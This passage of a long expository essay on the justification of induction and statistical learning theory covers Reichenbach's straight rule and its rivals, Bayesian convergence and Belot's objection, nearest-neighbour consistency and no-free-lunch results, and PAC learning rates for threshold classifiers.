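A delayed rule could estimate 0.9 for the first billion observations, whatever they are, and m/n after that. At one observation per second, its estimate would not depend on the data for almost 32 years. If an event has occurred 103 times in 1,000 observations, the straight rule estimates 0.103 and the delayed rule estimates 0.9. Yet, as with the learning method that flips a coin until it has a million examples, the delay changes neither the asymptotic guarantee nor the rate. The delayed rule is not always worse, because if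 the limit is 0.9, its initial estimate is exactly right.

Nielsen and Wofsey state the objection in general form in *Speed-Optimal Induction and Dynamic Coherence*. For any finite list of possible data sets and any estimates assigned to them, some convergent rule gives exactly those estimates, since it can follow the straight rule on all other data sets. Convergence alone therefore does not constrain what to conclude from the data in hand.

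Reichenbach had an answer to one kind of rival, the clairvoyant. A clairvoyant's estimates can also be written as m/n plus a correction, but nobody knows in advance that the correction tends to zero. Finding out would require induction, because one would have to compare the clairvoyant's past predictions with what happened. This answer doesn't work against the stubborn rule, whose correction provably reaches zero.

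### Risk and simplicity

Reichenbach thought the choice among convergent rules mattered little, because they all reach the same value if continued for long enough. He added that the straight rule carries the smallest risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach* calls these grounds vague, and making them precise does not obviously help. If "risk" means the largest possible error at the present sample size, the straight rule is not the safest, because after any finite run of observations the limit could still be anything from 0 to 1. With 103 occurrences in 1,000, the straight rule could be wrong by 0.897 and the stubborn rule by 0.9, but a rule that answers 0.5 could be wrong by at most 0.5. On this reading, the safest policy is another stubborn rule, one that answers 0.5 for as long as possible.

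In *The Theory of Probability*, Reichenbach instead treated the estimates of rival convergent rules as equivalent descriptions, so that one may pick the simplest. But according to the encyclopedia entry, they are equivalent only in the limit. An insurer who has seen 103 claims on 1,000 policies would charge very different premiums under estimates of 0.103 and 0.9. These estimates make different claims about the facts, so choosing between them by simplicity is not harmless, as it would be for two descriptions of the same facts.

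### Salmon's conditions on rules

Wesley Salmon, a student of Reichenbach, tried to exclude the rivals by other means. His *On Vindicating Induction* imposes two conditions. The normalising conditions require the estimates for a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes to be non-negative and add up to 1. A rule that gives 0.9 for every outcome fails, because its estimates for a ball that may be red, green or blue add up to 2.7.

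The criterion of linguistic invariance requires estimates not to depend on the choice of vocabulary. This excludes Laplace's rule, which estimates the frequency of a category seen m times in n draws as (m+1)/(n+k), where k is the number of categories. After three red balls in ten draws, the rule gives 33.3% for red if the categories are "red" and "not red", but 30.8% if they are "red", "green" and "blue".

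The first of two remaining difficulties is that a rule may use the order of the observations. For example, a rule could assign frequency 1 to whichever outcome came first and 0 to all the others for the first billion observations, then switch to m/n. Its estimates always add up to 1 and do not depend on how the outcomes are grouped. Requiring estimates to ignore order would exclude this rule, but a limiting frequency does depend on the order of the sequence, so that requirement seems hard to justify without something like the exchangeability assumption behind conformal prediction.

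The other difficulty affects the straight rule itself. Nelson Goodman's word "grue" applies to things first observed before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. If every emerald so far has been green, every emerald so far has also been grue, and the straight rule estimates both frequencies as 1. They cannot both be 1 in the limit, because an emerald first observed after the date cannot be both green and grue. Salmon proposed restricting the predicates to which the rule applies, but then the justification depends on a prior choice of vocabulary, which convergence does not supply. According to the encyclopedia entry, Salmon tried in vain to save the straight rule. In *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, Salmon admits that Reichenbach's arguments failed to persuade most philosophers.

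### Faster convergence and fewer changes of mind

Another approach is to require more than convergence, and in 1994 Juhl proposed speed-optimality. One rule beats another on a given sequence and tolerance if it comes within that tolerance of the limit, and stays there, from an earlier point. It is faster if it beats the other on some sequence and tolerance and the other never beats it. A convergent rule is speed-optimal if no convergent rule is faster. The straight rule is speed-optimal.

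Nielsen and Wofsey showed that a finite set of estimates belongs to some speed-optimal rule exactly when it is dynamically coherent, meaning that each estimate lies between the lowest and highest possible next estimates. For example, an estimate of 0.5 is incoherent if the next estimate will be 0.6 whatever happens. The stubborn rule breaks this condition when it switches. If the frequency so far is 0.1, its estimate is 0.9 at the billionth observation and will be about 0.1 at the next one, whatever that observation is.

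This is a genuine short-run constraint, but a weak one. Only the sudden switch violates it, since a constant estimate of 0.9 is perfectly coherent. A rule can also move away from 0.9 gradually:

$$\frac{m+0.9K}{n+K},\qquad K=10^{12}.$$

Nielsen and Wofsey show that every rule of this form is speed-optimal, however large K is. After a billion observations with 100 million occurrences, this rule's estimate is still 0.899.

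Formal learning theory counts changes of mind instead. Kelly says in *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery* that Reichenbach's vindication has almost no philosophical following today, but that it inspired this theory, which combines Reichenbach's standard of success with tools from logic and the theory of computation. In a standard example, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory*, an ornithologist examines ravens one at a time to learn whether all of them are black. One method answers "all black" until a raven of another colour appears, so it changes its answer at most once. Another answers "not all black" until it has seen 1,000 black ravens and then switches. It also converges to the truth, but if raven 1,001 is white it has to switch back, which makes two changes. Any convergent method that answers "not all black" after seeing only black ravens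 has the same weakness, because it must eventually switch if the ravens stay black, and a white one may appear afterwards.

Counting changes of mind also gives an answer to grue that doesn't depend on vocabulary. Suppose the candidates are "all emeralds are green" and, for each date, "green until then and blue afterwards". Someone who projects green changes their mind at most once. Someone who bets on a particular date may have to switch to "all green" when that date passes, and switch again if a blue emerald appears later. In *Reliable Reasoning*, a review of the philosophy book of the same name, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008) report a similar result for inferring causes from data. The most efficient convergent strategies are exactly those that follow a version of Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, at every stage.

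So this theory does recommend answers at finite sample sizes, and the raven argument does not need i.i.d. data. But the theory works for questions with a definite answer, and less well for the frequencies that concerned Reichenbach. The straight rule revises its estimate after almost every observation, while the stubborn rule makes no changes for a billion observations and then makes the same changes as the straight rule, so counting changes favours the stubborn rule. The number of changes also does not measure how likely the current answer is to be right. After 50 black ravens, the ornithologist has a reason to answer "all black" but no estimate of the chance that raven 51 is white.

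### What a finite-sample bound adds, and what it costs

A non-asymptotic bound does quantify the possible error. If the 1,000 observations are i.i.d., Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 103 occurrences, the interval runs from 6.0% to 14.6%, far below 0.9.

The inequality requires a probability model. In Reichenbach's setting, a sequence can begin with 103 occurrences in 1,000 and still have a limit of 0.9. If the observations are i.i.d. with a probability of 0.9, the inequality implies that the chance of so few occurrences is below 1 in 10⁵⁵¹. The data are identical in the two cases, so the difference comes from the model. Reichenbach acknowledged that nothing follows about rates of convergence without further assumptions, and according to the entry on Reichenbach, he could not assume i.i.d. trials without arguing in a circle. *Statistical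 learning theory and Occam's razor* likewise describes the i.i.d. assumption as a kind of "uniformity of nature" assumption.

A user can sometimes make the model true by sampling at random. For example, a pollster who draws names from an electoral register with a random-number generator needs no assumption about how the voters are arranged in it. But a user who wants to predict future cases can't draw a random sample of them.

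Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni's *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), the book that Kelly and Mayo-Wilson reviewed, brought statistical learning theory into this debate. In *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"* (2009), Harman and Kulkarni argue that justifying an inductive method means assessing how likely its conclusions are to be correct. They contrast the uniform guarantee of empirical risk minimisation with the universal consistency of structural risk minimisation. Structural risk minimisation searches an infinite series of increasingly rich classes of rules and balances a rule's fit to the data against how late in the series it appears.

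Kelly and Mayo-Wilson object that this leaves out the main point of structural risk minimisation. Vladimir Vapnik, who developed the theory with Alexey Chervonenkis, meant it chiefly for small samples. With a chosen probability, a rule's risk is at most its training error plus a penalty that depends on the sample size and the VC dimension, and the method picks the rule that minimises this sum. On this reading, its main justification is non-asymptotic. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson add that the bound holds only while the distribution does not change. For example, a rule that accurately predicts lung cancer from nicotine-stained clothes might fail once a government starts washing everyone's laundry.

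Strevens (2009) argues in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"* that a guarantee of convergence may justify a method, but not the beliefs that the method recommends today. A defender of convergence can tell a nervous traveller about to board a plane only that our theory of aerodynamics came from a method that will eventually reach the truth.

A finite-sample bound gives the traveller somewhat more, though less than it seems to. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* stresses that such bounds describe a procedure before the data arrive. The theorem alone does not imply that, after 103 occurrences in 1,000, the true frequency probably lies between 6.0% and 14.6%. Relying on that interval takes a further argument. One, following the statistician Ronald Fisher, is that either the interval contains the true value or something rare has happened. Another, following Jerzy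 Neyman, is that a person who always acts on such intervals will go wrong at most 5% of the time. Neither argument gives a probability for the particular belief, but both apply at the sample size actually used.

The same paper defends a preference for simplicity with an argument much like Reichenbach's. Finite-sample guarantees for very flexible classes of rules require trading fit for simplicity, even if the truth is complicated. Like the physician's, this is a claim about necessary means to an end. The argument also faces a milder form of the problem of rival rules. The paper proves that empirical risk minimisation cannot provide the weaker kind of guarantee that structural risk minimisation gives for these classes, but notes that no theorem excludes every other method. Cross-validation, which compares rules on data held back from training, is a possible rival.

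### Bayesian convergence and Belot's criticism

Bayesians have their own convergence argument. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over everything that might happen, and updates it by conditioning on the data. *Pride and Probability* traces the philosophical use of convergence theorems back to Leonard Savage in 1954. Let H be any hypothesis whose truth or falsity is determined by the full infinite sequence of observations. By a theorem of Paul Lévy, the Bayesian's probability for H given the first n observations tends to 1 if H is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of sequences with prior probability zero.

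This too implies nothing about the estimate at any particular sample size. With K = 10¹², the gradual rule above gives exactly the estimate of a Bayesian whose prior is a suitable Beta distribution concentrated near 0.9. That agent's estimate will converge, but it is still 0.899 after a billion observations with a relative frequency of 0.1.

In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot raised a different objection. The agent's own prior assigns probability zero to the exceptional sequences, so the theorem makes every Bayesian certain of reaching the truth. Belot argues that this requires a kind of arrogance of rational agents, and counts the theorems as a liability for Bayesianism.

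In one example of an exception, an agent gives probability one half to a fair coin and one half to H, the hypothesis that a sequence of 0s and 1s eventually contains only 0s. Under H, the agent supposes that the first L places are coin flips and the rest are 0s, with probability 2^(−L−1) for each L = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the 1s fall at places 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on for ever, H is false. Yet after 999 observations, the last 899 of which are 0s, the agent's odds in favour of H exceed 2⁷⁹⁸ to 1. The next observation is a 1, and the odds drop to 1 to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. They keep swinging back and forth for ever. This does not contradict the theorem, because the agent initially gave this sequence probability zero. Belot argues that for open-minded agents such failures are typical in a topological sense, yet the agent must be certain that they will not happen.

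Adam Elga's reply, *Bayesian Humility*, gives up countable additivity, the axiom that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Without it, an agent can coherently doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that the proposed priors allow an agent's probabilities to converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. Other Bayesians keep the axiom and read the theorem as an idealisation of learning from a large but finite number of observations. They then need to say how large that number is, which depends on the prior.

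## The nearest-neighbour classifier

The nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one, whereas Reichenbach's straight rule estimates a frequency from all past observations. For example, a spam filter might represent each message as a point in d-dimensional space, with coordinates such as its length and its share of capital letters, and copy the label of the nearest stored point. A common variant takes a majority vote among the k nearest examples. The examples are again i.i.d. draws from an unknown distribution, but the rule requires no assumption about the form of that distribution.

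### The limit with one neighbour

In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart worked out how the nearest-neighbour classifier's error changes as the number of examples n grows. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x has label 1. The best predictor picks the more likely label and errs with probability r(x), the smaller of η(x) and 1−η(x), so the Bayes risk R\* is the average of r(X).

When n is very large, the nearest neighbour of X lies almost exactly at X, so its label is nearly a second, independent draw with the same probabilities as the true label. The rule errs when the two draws differ, which happens with probability 2η(1−η), or equivalently 2r(1−r). Averaging over inputs gives

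$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\,R(\hat f_n)=\mathbb{E}\,[2r(X)(1-r(X))]=2R^*-2\,\mathbb{E}\,[r(X)^2]\le 2R^*(1-R^*).$$

The last step holds because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. With a Bayes risk of 5%, the limiting error is therefore between 5% and 9.5%. It is 9.5% if every message has the same 5% chance of an unexpected label, and 5% if a tenth of the messages are equally likely to have either label and the rest are unambiguous, since no rule can do better than chance on that tenth.

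Cover and Hart assumed that X has a density and that both the density and η are continuous almost everywhere. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave two short proofs without these conditions, one essentially due to Charles Stone. The limit therefore exists for every distribution, however irregular η is.

The Cover–Hart limit applies to the error averaged over training sets, and the error from a single training set can behave differently. Suppose all messages have the same description and 30% are spam. If ties go to the earliest stored example, the filter always predicts that example's label, however many examples it stores. Its error stays at 30% if that label was "genuine" and 70% if it was "spam", while the average over training sets is 42%. Devroye proved that when no single input has positive probability, the error from one growing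 training set converges in probability to the Cover–Hart limit.

The expected error does not always fall with each new example. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996) give a one-dimensional case in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*. Suppose 10% of messages are spam and all lie at 0, while genuine messages are spread evenly between −1,000 and 1,000. The expected error is 18% with one stored example and 19.1% with two, although it tends to zero as the number of examples grows.

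### More neighbours

A vote among several neighbours averages out some of the noise in their labels. If every input has a 5% chance of an unexpected label, the limiting error is 9.5% with one neighbour, 5.7% with three and 5.1% with five. For every distribution, increasing the number of neighbours k from one odd number to the next never raises the limiting error, and a bound in Devroye (1981), *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination*, implies that the limit for k = 101 is at most 1.04 times the Bayes risk.

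For the error to reach the Bayes risk itself, k has to grow. Stone proved in 1977 that the expected error tends to R\* for every distribution if k tends to infinity and k/n tends to zero, as when k is the square root of n. According to Devroye and colleagues, this was the first proof that a universally consistent method exists.

The proof treats the share of 1s among the k neighbours as an estimate η̂(x) of η(x), and uses the fact that the excess risk is at most twice the root mean squared error of η̂. Noise in the k labels adds at most 1/(4k) to the mean squared error, and this term vanishes as k grows. There is also error because the neighbours are not exactly at x. Since k/n tends to zero, even the k-th neighbour gets arbitrarily close to x, so this error vanishes too if η is continuous.

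If η is not continuous, Stone replaces it with a continuous function that is nearly equal to it on average. This would fail if neighbours fell unusually often where the two functions differ, but that could happen only if a few training points were neighbours to a very large number of inputs. A geometric argument rules this out. The space around a point can be divided into narrow cones with their tips at that point. Within one cone, a point near the tip is closer to the points further out than the tip is, so the tip can be among the k nearest neighbours of at most k points in that cone. The number of cones depends only on d. The standard bound on it is about 4.9^d, or 7.4 million for d = 10, but a fixed constant of any size does not affect the limit.

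This geometric argument can fail outside Euclidean space. Hanneke, Kontorovich and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Bayes consistency in metric spaces*, note that voting among the k nearest neighbours is not consistent in every metric space. They construct a different method, based on a single neighbour, that is universally consistent in every metric space where any method is.

Asymptotic results about k can also mislead at a given sample size. With k fixed, no weighting of the votes has a lower limiting error than equal weights. Devroye and colleagues warn that this is no reason to avoid unequal weights at a particular n, and report that unequal weights are an advantage when k grows with n. A plausible reason is that at finite n the tenth neighbour is further away than the first, and so predicts the label less well.

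### Random labels defeat every method

Stone's theorem does not bound the sample size needed to get close to the Bayes risk, and no single bound could hold for every distribution. Devroye proved in 1982 that for any learning method, any sample size n and any ε > 0, there is a distribution with zero Bayes risk on which the method's expected error is at least 1/2 − ε.

The core of the proof is short. Take K = 10n possible inputs, all equally likely, and fix the label of each one by a single toss of a fair coin. From then on the label is a function of the input, so someone who knew all the tosses would never err, and the Bayes risk is zero. The learner sees n examples, which cover at most a tenth of the inputs. For the other inputs, the training data contain no information about the tosses, so any prediction is wrong with probability 1/2. Averaged over the tosses, the error is at least 0.9 ×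 0.5 = 45%. At least one way of assigning the labels must give an error no lower than this average, and it defines the bad distribution. The exact calculation allows for repeated inputs in the sample:

$$\text{average error}\;\ge\;\frac12\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)^{n}.$$

As K grows with n fixed, the right-hand side tends to 1/2.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) call a result of this kind the no-free-lunch theorem in *Understanding Machine Learning*. Their main version uses only twice as many inputs as examples, so the expected error on the worst labelling is at least 1/4. Hirata (2025) gives a computer-checked proof in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

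Averaged over all possible labellings, every method, including guessing, is wrong on half of the inputs missing from the training data. But that average gives every labelling the same weight, and nearly all labellings of a large set have no pattern. Someone who has reason to expect similar inputs to have similar labels also has reason to prefer nearest neighbours to guessing.

The theorem leaves universal consistency intact because the bad distribution changes with n. Fix K = 10,000 inputs and let the sample grow:

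| Examples n | Expected share of inputs not yet seen | Average error on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 45.2% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 18.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.002% |

The nearest-neighbour rule soon learns the label of every input in this distribution. Making it perform poorly again at n = 100,000 requires a new distribution with a million inputs.

### One distribution with slow convergence

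No method can guarantee a rate for every distribution either, even if the constant may depend on the distribution. Here a single distribution is bad at all sample sizes, a difference that Devroye and Lugosi (1995) emphasise in *Lower bounds in pattern recognition and learning*. Cover showed in 1968 that for any method and any power n^(−a), however small a is, some distribution keeps the excess risk above n^(−a) at infinitely many sample sizes. Devroye (1982) extended this to every sequence that tends to zero in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*. Devroye and colleagues then proved a version for every n, provided that the sequence never increases and starts at 1/16 or less.

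For any learning method, there is a distribution with zero Bayes risk on which the expected error after n training examples is at least 1/(16 + log₁₀ n) for every n. The error is therefore at least 4% for the first billion examples, and at least 1% until n exceeds 10⁸⁴. A universally consistent method will still reach zero error in the limit.

The construction is an infinite version of the random labels. The inputs form an infinite list whose probabilities fall so slowly that the inputs after the first n have a total probability of at least 8aₙ, where aₙ is the chosen sequence. After n examples the learner has seen at most n labels, so its average error is at least half of that total, or 4aₙ. The random labels could happen to be easy at some sample size, but the chance that the error after n examples is below 2aₙ is at most e^(−2n). These chances add up to less than 16% over all n, so some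 labelling gives an error of at least 2aₙ at every n.

The Cover–Hart inequality applies to the limit of the nearest-neighbour error as n grows. The error on a test set is measured at one value of n, so it does not give a lower bound on the Bayes risk. A limiting error of 45% would imply a Bayes risk of at least 34%, so no method could do much better. But with random labels on 10n inputs, the measured error is about 45% and the Bayes risk is zero.

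### What a smoothness assumption buys

A guarantee at finite n requires a restriction on the distribution, and smoothness alone is not enough. Devroye and colleagues include an exercise to prove that both negative results still hold when X is uniform on an interval and η has derivatives of every order. A smooth function can still oscillate arbitrarily fast between the training points.

Quantifying the smoothness of η gives a bound on the expected error. Suppose η is Lipschitz with constant c, meaning that moving an input by a distance s changes η by at most cs. Let the inputs lie in the d-dimensional unit cube, and let X′ be the nearest neighbour of X. The labels of X and X′ differ with probability at most 2η(X)(1−η(X)) + |η(X)−η(X′)|, so the expected error is at most 2R\* plus c times the expected distance from X to X′.

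To bound the distance, cut the cube into T^d boxes of side 1/T. If the box that contains X also contains a training example, the neighbour is no further away than the box's diagonal, √d/T. Otherwise it is at most √d away. For a box of probability p, the chance that X lands in it and no training example does is p(1−p)ⁿ, which is never more than 1/(en). Adding up all the boxes gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X-X'\rVert\;\le\;\sqrt d\left(\frac1T+\frac{T^d}{en}\right).$$

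Small boxes make the first term small but are more often empty. A side of about n^(−1/(d+1)) balances the two terms and, with some room for rounding, leads to the bound that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give for one neighbour:

$$\mathbb{E}\,R(\hat f_n)\;\le\;2R^*+4c\sqrt d\;n^{-1/(d+1)}.$$

It holds at every n, and its constants are explicit. Cesa-Bianchi (2024), in *Risk Analysis for Nearest-Neighbor*, proves a bound of the same form and points out that it compares the rule directly with the Bayes risk. The no-free-lunch theorem rules this out without assumptions. With c = 1, the number of examples that brings the second term down to 0.05 is:

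| Dimension d | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 1.4 million |
| 5 | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 10 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 20 | 4 × 10⁵³ |

With ten variables and a million examples, the second term is 3.6, so the bound permits an error of 360% and is vacuous.

This is the curse of dimensionality, and the looseness of the proof explains only part of it. A million points in ten dimensions are about as dense as a grid with four points along each axis. If the inputs are uniform on the ten-dimensional cube, the average distance to the nearest neighbour stays above 0.05 until n is about 2 × 10¹², which is far below 3 × 10²⁶ but still far more points than anyone has.

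Other methods have the same problem if they can rely only on Lipschitz smoothness. For a whole number c, a grid with spacing 1/c in the cube has (c+1)^d points, and every way of labelling them 0 or 1 is compatible with the constant c. The random-label argument therefore applies. With c = 9 and d = 10 there are 10¹⁰ grid points, and every method has an expected error of at least 45% on some such distribution after a billion examples. With c = 1 the only grid points are the 1,024 corners of the cube, so the argument rules out a good guarantee only for samples of a few hundred. This is far below 3 × 10²⁶, so the table shows what this theorem requires, which may be far more than the rule needs.

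Using more neighbours lowers the factor of 2 but raises the other term. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's bound for k neighbours, 2R\* becomes (1+√(8/k))R\*, and the coefficient 4c√d in the other term becomes 6c√d + k. With k = 100, c = 1 and d = 10, the factor falls from 2 to 1.28 and the coefficient rises from 13 to 119.

### Margins and intrinsic dimension

The Lipschitz condition does not account for two features that make many real problems easier. The first is that η may be far from one half for most inputs. A filter that estimates η as 0.7 when it is really 0.95 still makes the right decision, because both values are above one half. If the root mean squared error of η̂ is 0.1, the general inequality behind Stone's proof bounds the excess risk at 20 percentage points. If η is also always at least 0.4 away from one half, a sharper inequality in Devroye and colleagues lowers the bound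 to 5 percentage points.

The margin condition, due to Alexandre Tsybakov, is less strict. It requires the probability that η(X) is within t of one half to be at most a constant times t^β, so a larger β means fewer borderline inputs. In *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014), Chaudhuri and Dasgupta combined it with a smoothness condition suited to nearest neighbours. Within a small ball around x, the average of η may differ from η(x) by at most a constant times the ball's probability to the power λ. For a suitable k, the excess risk then shrinks at the rate

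$$n^{-\lambda(1+\beta)/(2\lambda+1)}.$$

If η is Lipschitz and X has a density bounded away from zero on the cube, λ is 1/d and the exponent is (1+β)/(d+2). Halving the excess risk in ten dimensions then takes 4,096 times as much data when β = 0, 64 times as much when β = 1 and four times as much when β = 5. According to *Minimax rates for cost-sensitive learning on manifolds with approximate nearest neighbours* (2018), no method has a better rate under the corresponding smoothness and margin conditions. The rate also improves on the Lipschitz bound because it concerns the distance to R\* rather than to 2R\*. But its constant depends on the distribution, so it does not give the sample size needed for a target risk.

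It also helps if data with many variables vary in only a few ways. Photographs of one object have thousands of pixels, but if only the camera's two angles change, the images all lie near a two-dimensional surface. The box argument still applies almost unchanged, because only boxes that the data can reach matter. Suppose the inputs lie on a surface in the ten-dimensional cube that passes through about T² boxes instead of all T¹⁰. The second term becomes 4c√10·n^(−1/3), and with c = 1 it reaches 0.05 at about 16 million examples instead of 3 × 10²⁶. The user does not need to know that the surface exists, because the one-neighbour rule is the same either way. *Minimax rates for cost-sensitive learning on manifolds with approximate nearest neighbours* reports similar results for any metric space with a low doubling dimension, which measures how many balls of half the radius it takes to cover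 a ball.

### What practical success implies

Devroye and colleagues doubt that theorems with such conditions have much practical value, because data cannot reveal whether η satisfies them. No finite sample can establish a value for c, since η could have a narrow spike between any two training points. The conditions are more useful for explaining why a method works than for calculating a sample size.

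Testing whether nearest neighbours work on a given problem is much easier. If the one-neighbour rule makes 300 errors on 10,000 fresh examples, the exact binomial bound limits its risk to about 3.3% at 95% confidence, with no assumption about η. The rule errs exactly when an input and its nearest neighbour have different labels, so the error rate also directly measures how often neighbours agree. This result rules out the random-label distributions, on which neighbours agree half the time. The error rate does not show whether the agreement comes from wide margins, low intrinsic dimension or something else, so it does not predict how fast the error would fall with more data.

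Agreement also depends on what "near" means. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) attributes the method's popularity largely to its empirical success, and gives as one reason that users can choose the distance or learn it from data. Two photographs of the same face can differ in nearly every pixel but be close in a trained neural network's internal representation. When distance is measured in that representation, much of the learning takes place before the nearest-neighbour rule is applied. If the network was trained on other data, the theorems above apply to the new distance without change. If it was trained on the same labelled examples, the distance depends on their labels, and the step that treats a neighbour's label as a fresh draw no longer holds.

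## Threshold classifiers and learning rates

Finite-sample guarantees for nearest neighbours required an assumption about how smoothly the label probabilities vary. Another option is to restrict the classifiers, and one of the simplest restrictions is to a single cut-off. A threshold classifier labels an input x positive if x is at least t and negative otherwise, so learning means choosing t. A spam filter might flag every message with at least t links, which puts the threshold on the whole numbers. A filter based on the share of capital letters would have its threshold on the real line. In the worst case, the error falls at the same rate for both filters, but the link filter can learn much faster if the distribution stays fixed as the data grow.

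### VC dimension and the PAC guarantee

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is the size of the largest set of points that a hypothesis class shatters, meaning that its members can label the points in every possible way. Thresholds can label the single number 5 either way, with t = 5 or t = 6. But no threshold makes 3 positive and 5 negative, so d = 1 on both the real line and the whole numbers. Classifiers that are positive on one interval have d = 2, and classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line have d = 3.

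Suppose for now that some classifier in the class is perfect. In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee for this case. The guarantee is a uniform bound, meaning that one sample size, set by ε and δ, must bring the error down to ε with probability at least 1−δ for every distribution of inputs and every perfect classifier in the class. Such a guarantee is possible exactly when d is finite.

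For thresholds the proof is short. Consider the band of inputs just below the true threshold that has total probability ε, and a similar band just above it. If the training data include an input from each band, any threshold that fits the data lies between those two inputs, so its error is at most ε. The n examples all miss a given band with probability (1−ε)ⁿ, so

$$P(\text{error}>\varepsilon)\le 2(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

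With 368 examples, the error is therefore at most 1% with 95% confidence. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, use the same argument to bound the expected error after n examples by 2/n, which is 0.2% at n = 1,000.

For a general class, Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved that the optimal sample size is of order

$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

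The number of examples needed grows with d because some inputs can be rare. Suppose the class shatters d points, one of which has probability 1 − 8ε while the others share the remaining 8ε equally. The others can have any labels, so if their labels are random, a learner who has seen fewer than half of them has an expected error of at least 2ε. This kind of argument gives a lower bound of (d−1)/(32ε) examples for small ε and δ. With d = 101 and ε = 1%, every method needs at least 313 examples.

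Empirical risk minimisation can need more than the optimal number of training examples, by a factor of up to about ln(1/ε). Hanneke and Xu illustrate this with classifiers that label exactly one whole number positive. Suppose the inputs are 1,000 equally likely numbers, all negative. Empirical risk minimisation may put its one positive label on any number missing from the data. It can therefore have an error of 0.1% until it has seen all 1,000 numbers, which takes about 7,500 examples on average. Hanneke removed the extra factor with a majority vote among classifiers trained on many overlapping parts of the data. Larsen (2022) proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that bagging, a much older and simpler voting method that trains each classifier on a random resample of the data, also needs only the optimal number of examples up to a constant factor.

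### When no threshold is perfect

Some genuine messages contain many links, so a real filter can at best approach the error of the best threshold. The worst-case excess error is then of order √(d/n), as Bartlett and colleagues report, because the learner has to infer from noisy examples which label is more common.

Suppose every message has three links, and either 51.2% or 48.8% of messages are spam. After 1,000 examples, the more common label in the data is the wrong choice about 23% of the time. A wrong choice raises the error rate by 2.4 percentage points, so the average excess error is about 0.54 points, and no method can do better in both cases. A larger difference between the label frequencies would be easier to detect, and a smaller one would add less error when the choice is wrong. The difference that maximizes the average excess error shrinks like 1/√n, and so does that error. Halving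 the worst-case excess error therefore takes four times as much data, but only twice as much when some threshold is perfect.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that empirical risk minimisation loses no logarithmic factor here, unlike in the noise-free case.

### One distribution and a growing sample

Return to the noise-free case and suppose the true threshold is three links. Messages with exactly two links and messages with exactly three each make up a share p of all mail. If the training data contain both kinds, the only threshold that fits is 3, and the error is exactly zero. The probability that the data lack one of them is at most

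$$2(1-p)^n.$$

With p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.00009. The formula is the same as in the PAC argument, with p in place of ε. Unlike ε, which the user chooses, p is an unknown property of the mail.

The 1/n rate returns if an opponent can choose p after learning n, as it did for the learner choosing between two predictors that disagree on a fraction p of inputs. This time the result holds for every method, because the opponent tosses a fair coin to choose a threshold of 3 or 4. The opponent also gives messages with three links a probability of p and makes all other messages genuine ones with no links. If the training data contain no message with three links, every method mislabels such messages half the time on average. The expected error of any method is therefore at least p(1−p)ⁿ/2.

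| Examples n | Lower bound on error, p = 0.01 | Lower bound on error, p = 1/(n+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 0.00002% | 0.018% |
| 10,000 | about 10⁻⁴⁴% | 0.0018% |

The values in the last column fall only as fast as 1/n, so no method can have a faster worst-case rate, although each row of that column uses a different distribution.

### Three possible rates

Bousquet and colleagues call a class learnable at rate R(n) if a single method has an expected error of at most C·R(cn) on every distribution for which the class contains classifiers with error arbitrarily close to zero. The constants C and c may depend on the distribution. The researchers showed that, apart from a few trivial classes, the best achievable rate is always exponential, linear (1/n) or arbitrarily slow.

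Every finite class has an exponential rate. If a class H contains |H| classifiers and their smallest positive error is ε, the probability that some imperfect classifier fits all n examples is at most |H|(1−ε)ⁿ. The infinite class of thresholds on the whole numbers also has an exponential rate.

The expected error of threshold classifiers on the real line falls at a linear rate, of order 1/n. If the shares of capital letters are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a learner who puts t in the middle of the gap in the data around the true threshold has an expected error of about 1/(2n), or 0.05% at n = 1,000. Schuurmans proved in 1997 that for each method there is some distribution on which the error is at least of order 1/n at infinitely many sample sizes. The bound can't apply to every distribution, because a method that happened to guess the true threshold would have no error.

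A class can have an exponential rate even when no PAC guarantee is possible. Bousquet and colleagues give an example in which the inputs form separate groups of size 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each classifier marks some subset of one group as positive and everything else as negative. The VC dimension is infinite, because the class shatters every group. An opponent who knows n can choose a group of 10n items with random labels, and the expected error is then at least 45%, by the same argument as for nearest neighbours. But under any fixed distribution, only finitely many items are positive. A learner that marks only the positive items it has seen makes an error only if a positive item is missing from the data, and the probability of this falls exponentially with n.

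### The trees that determine the rate

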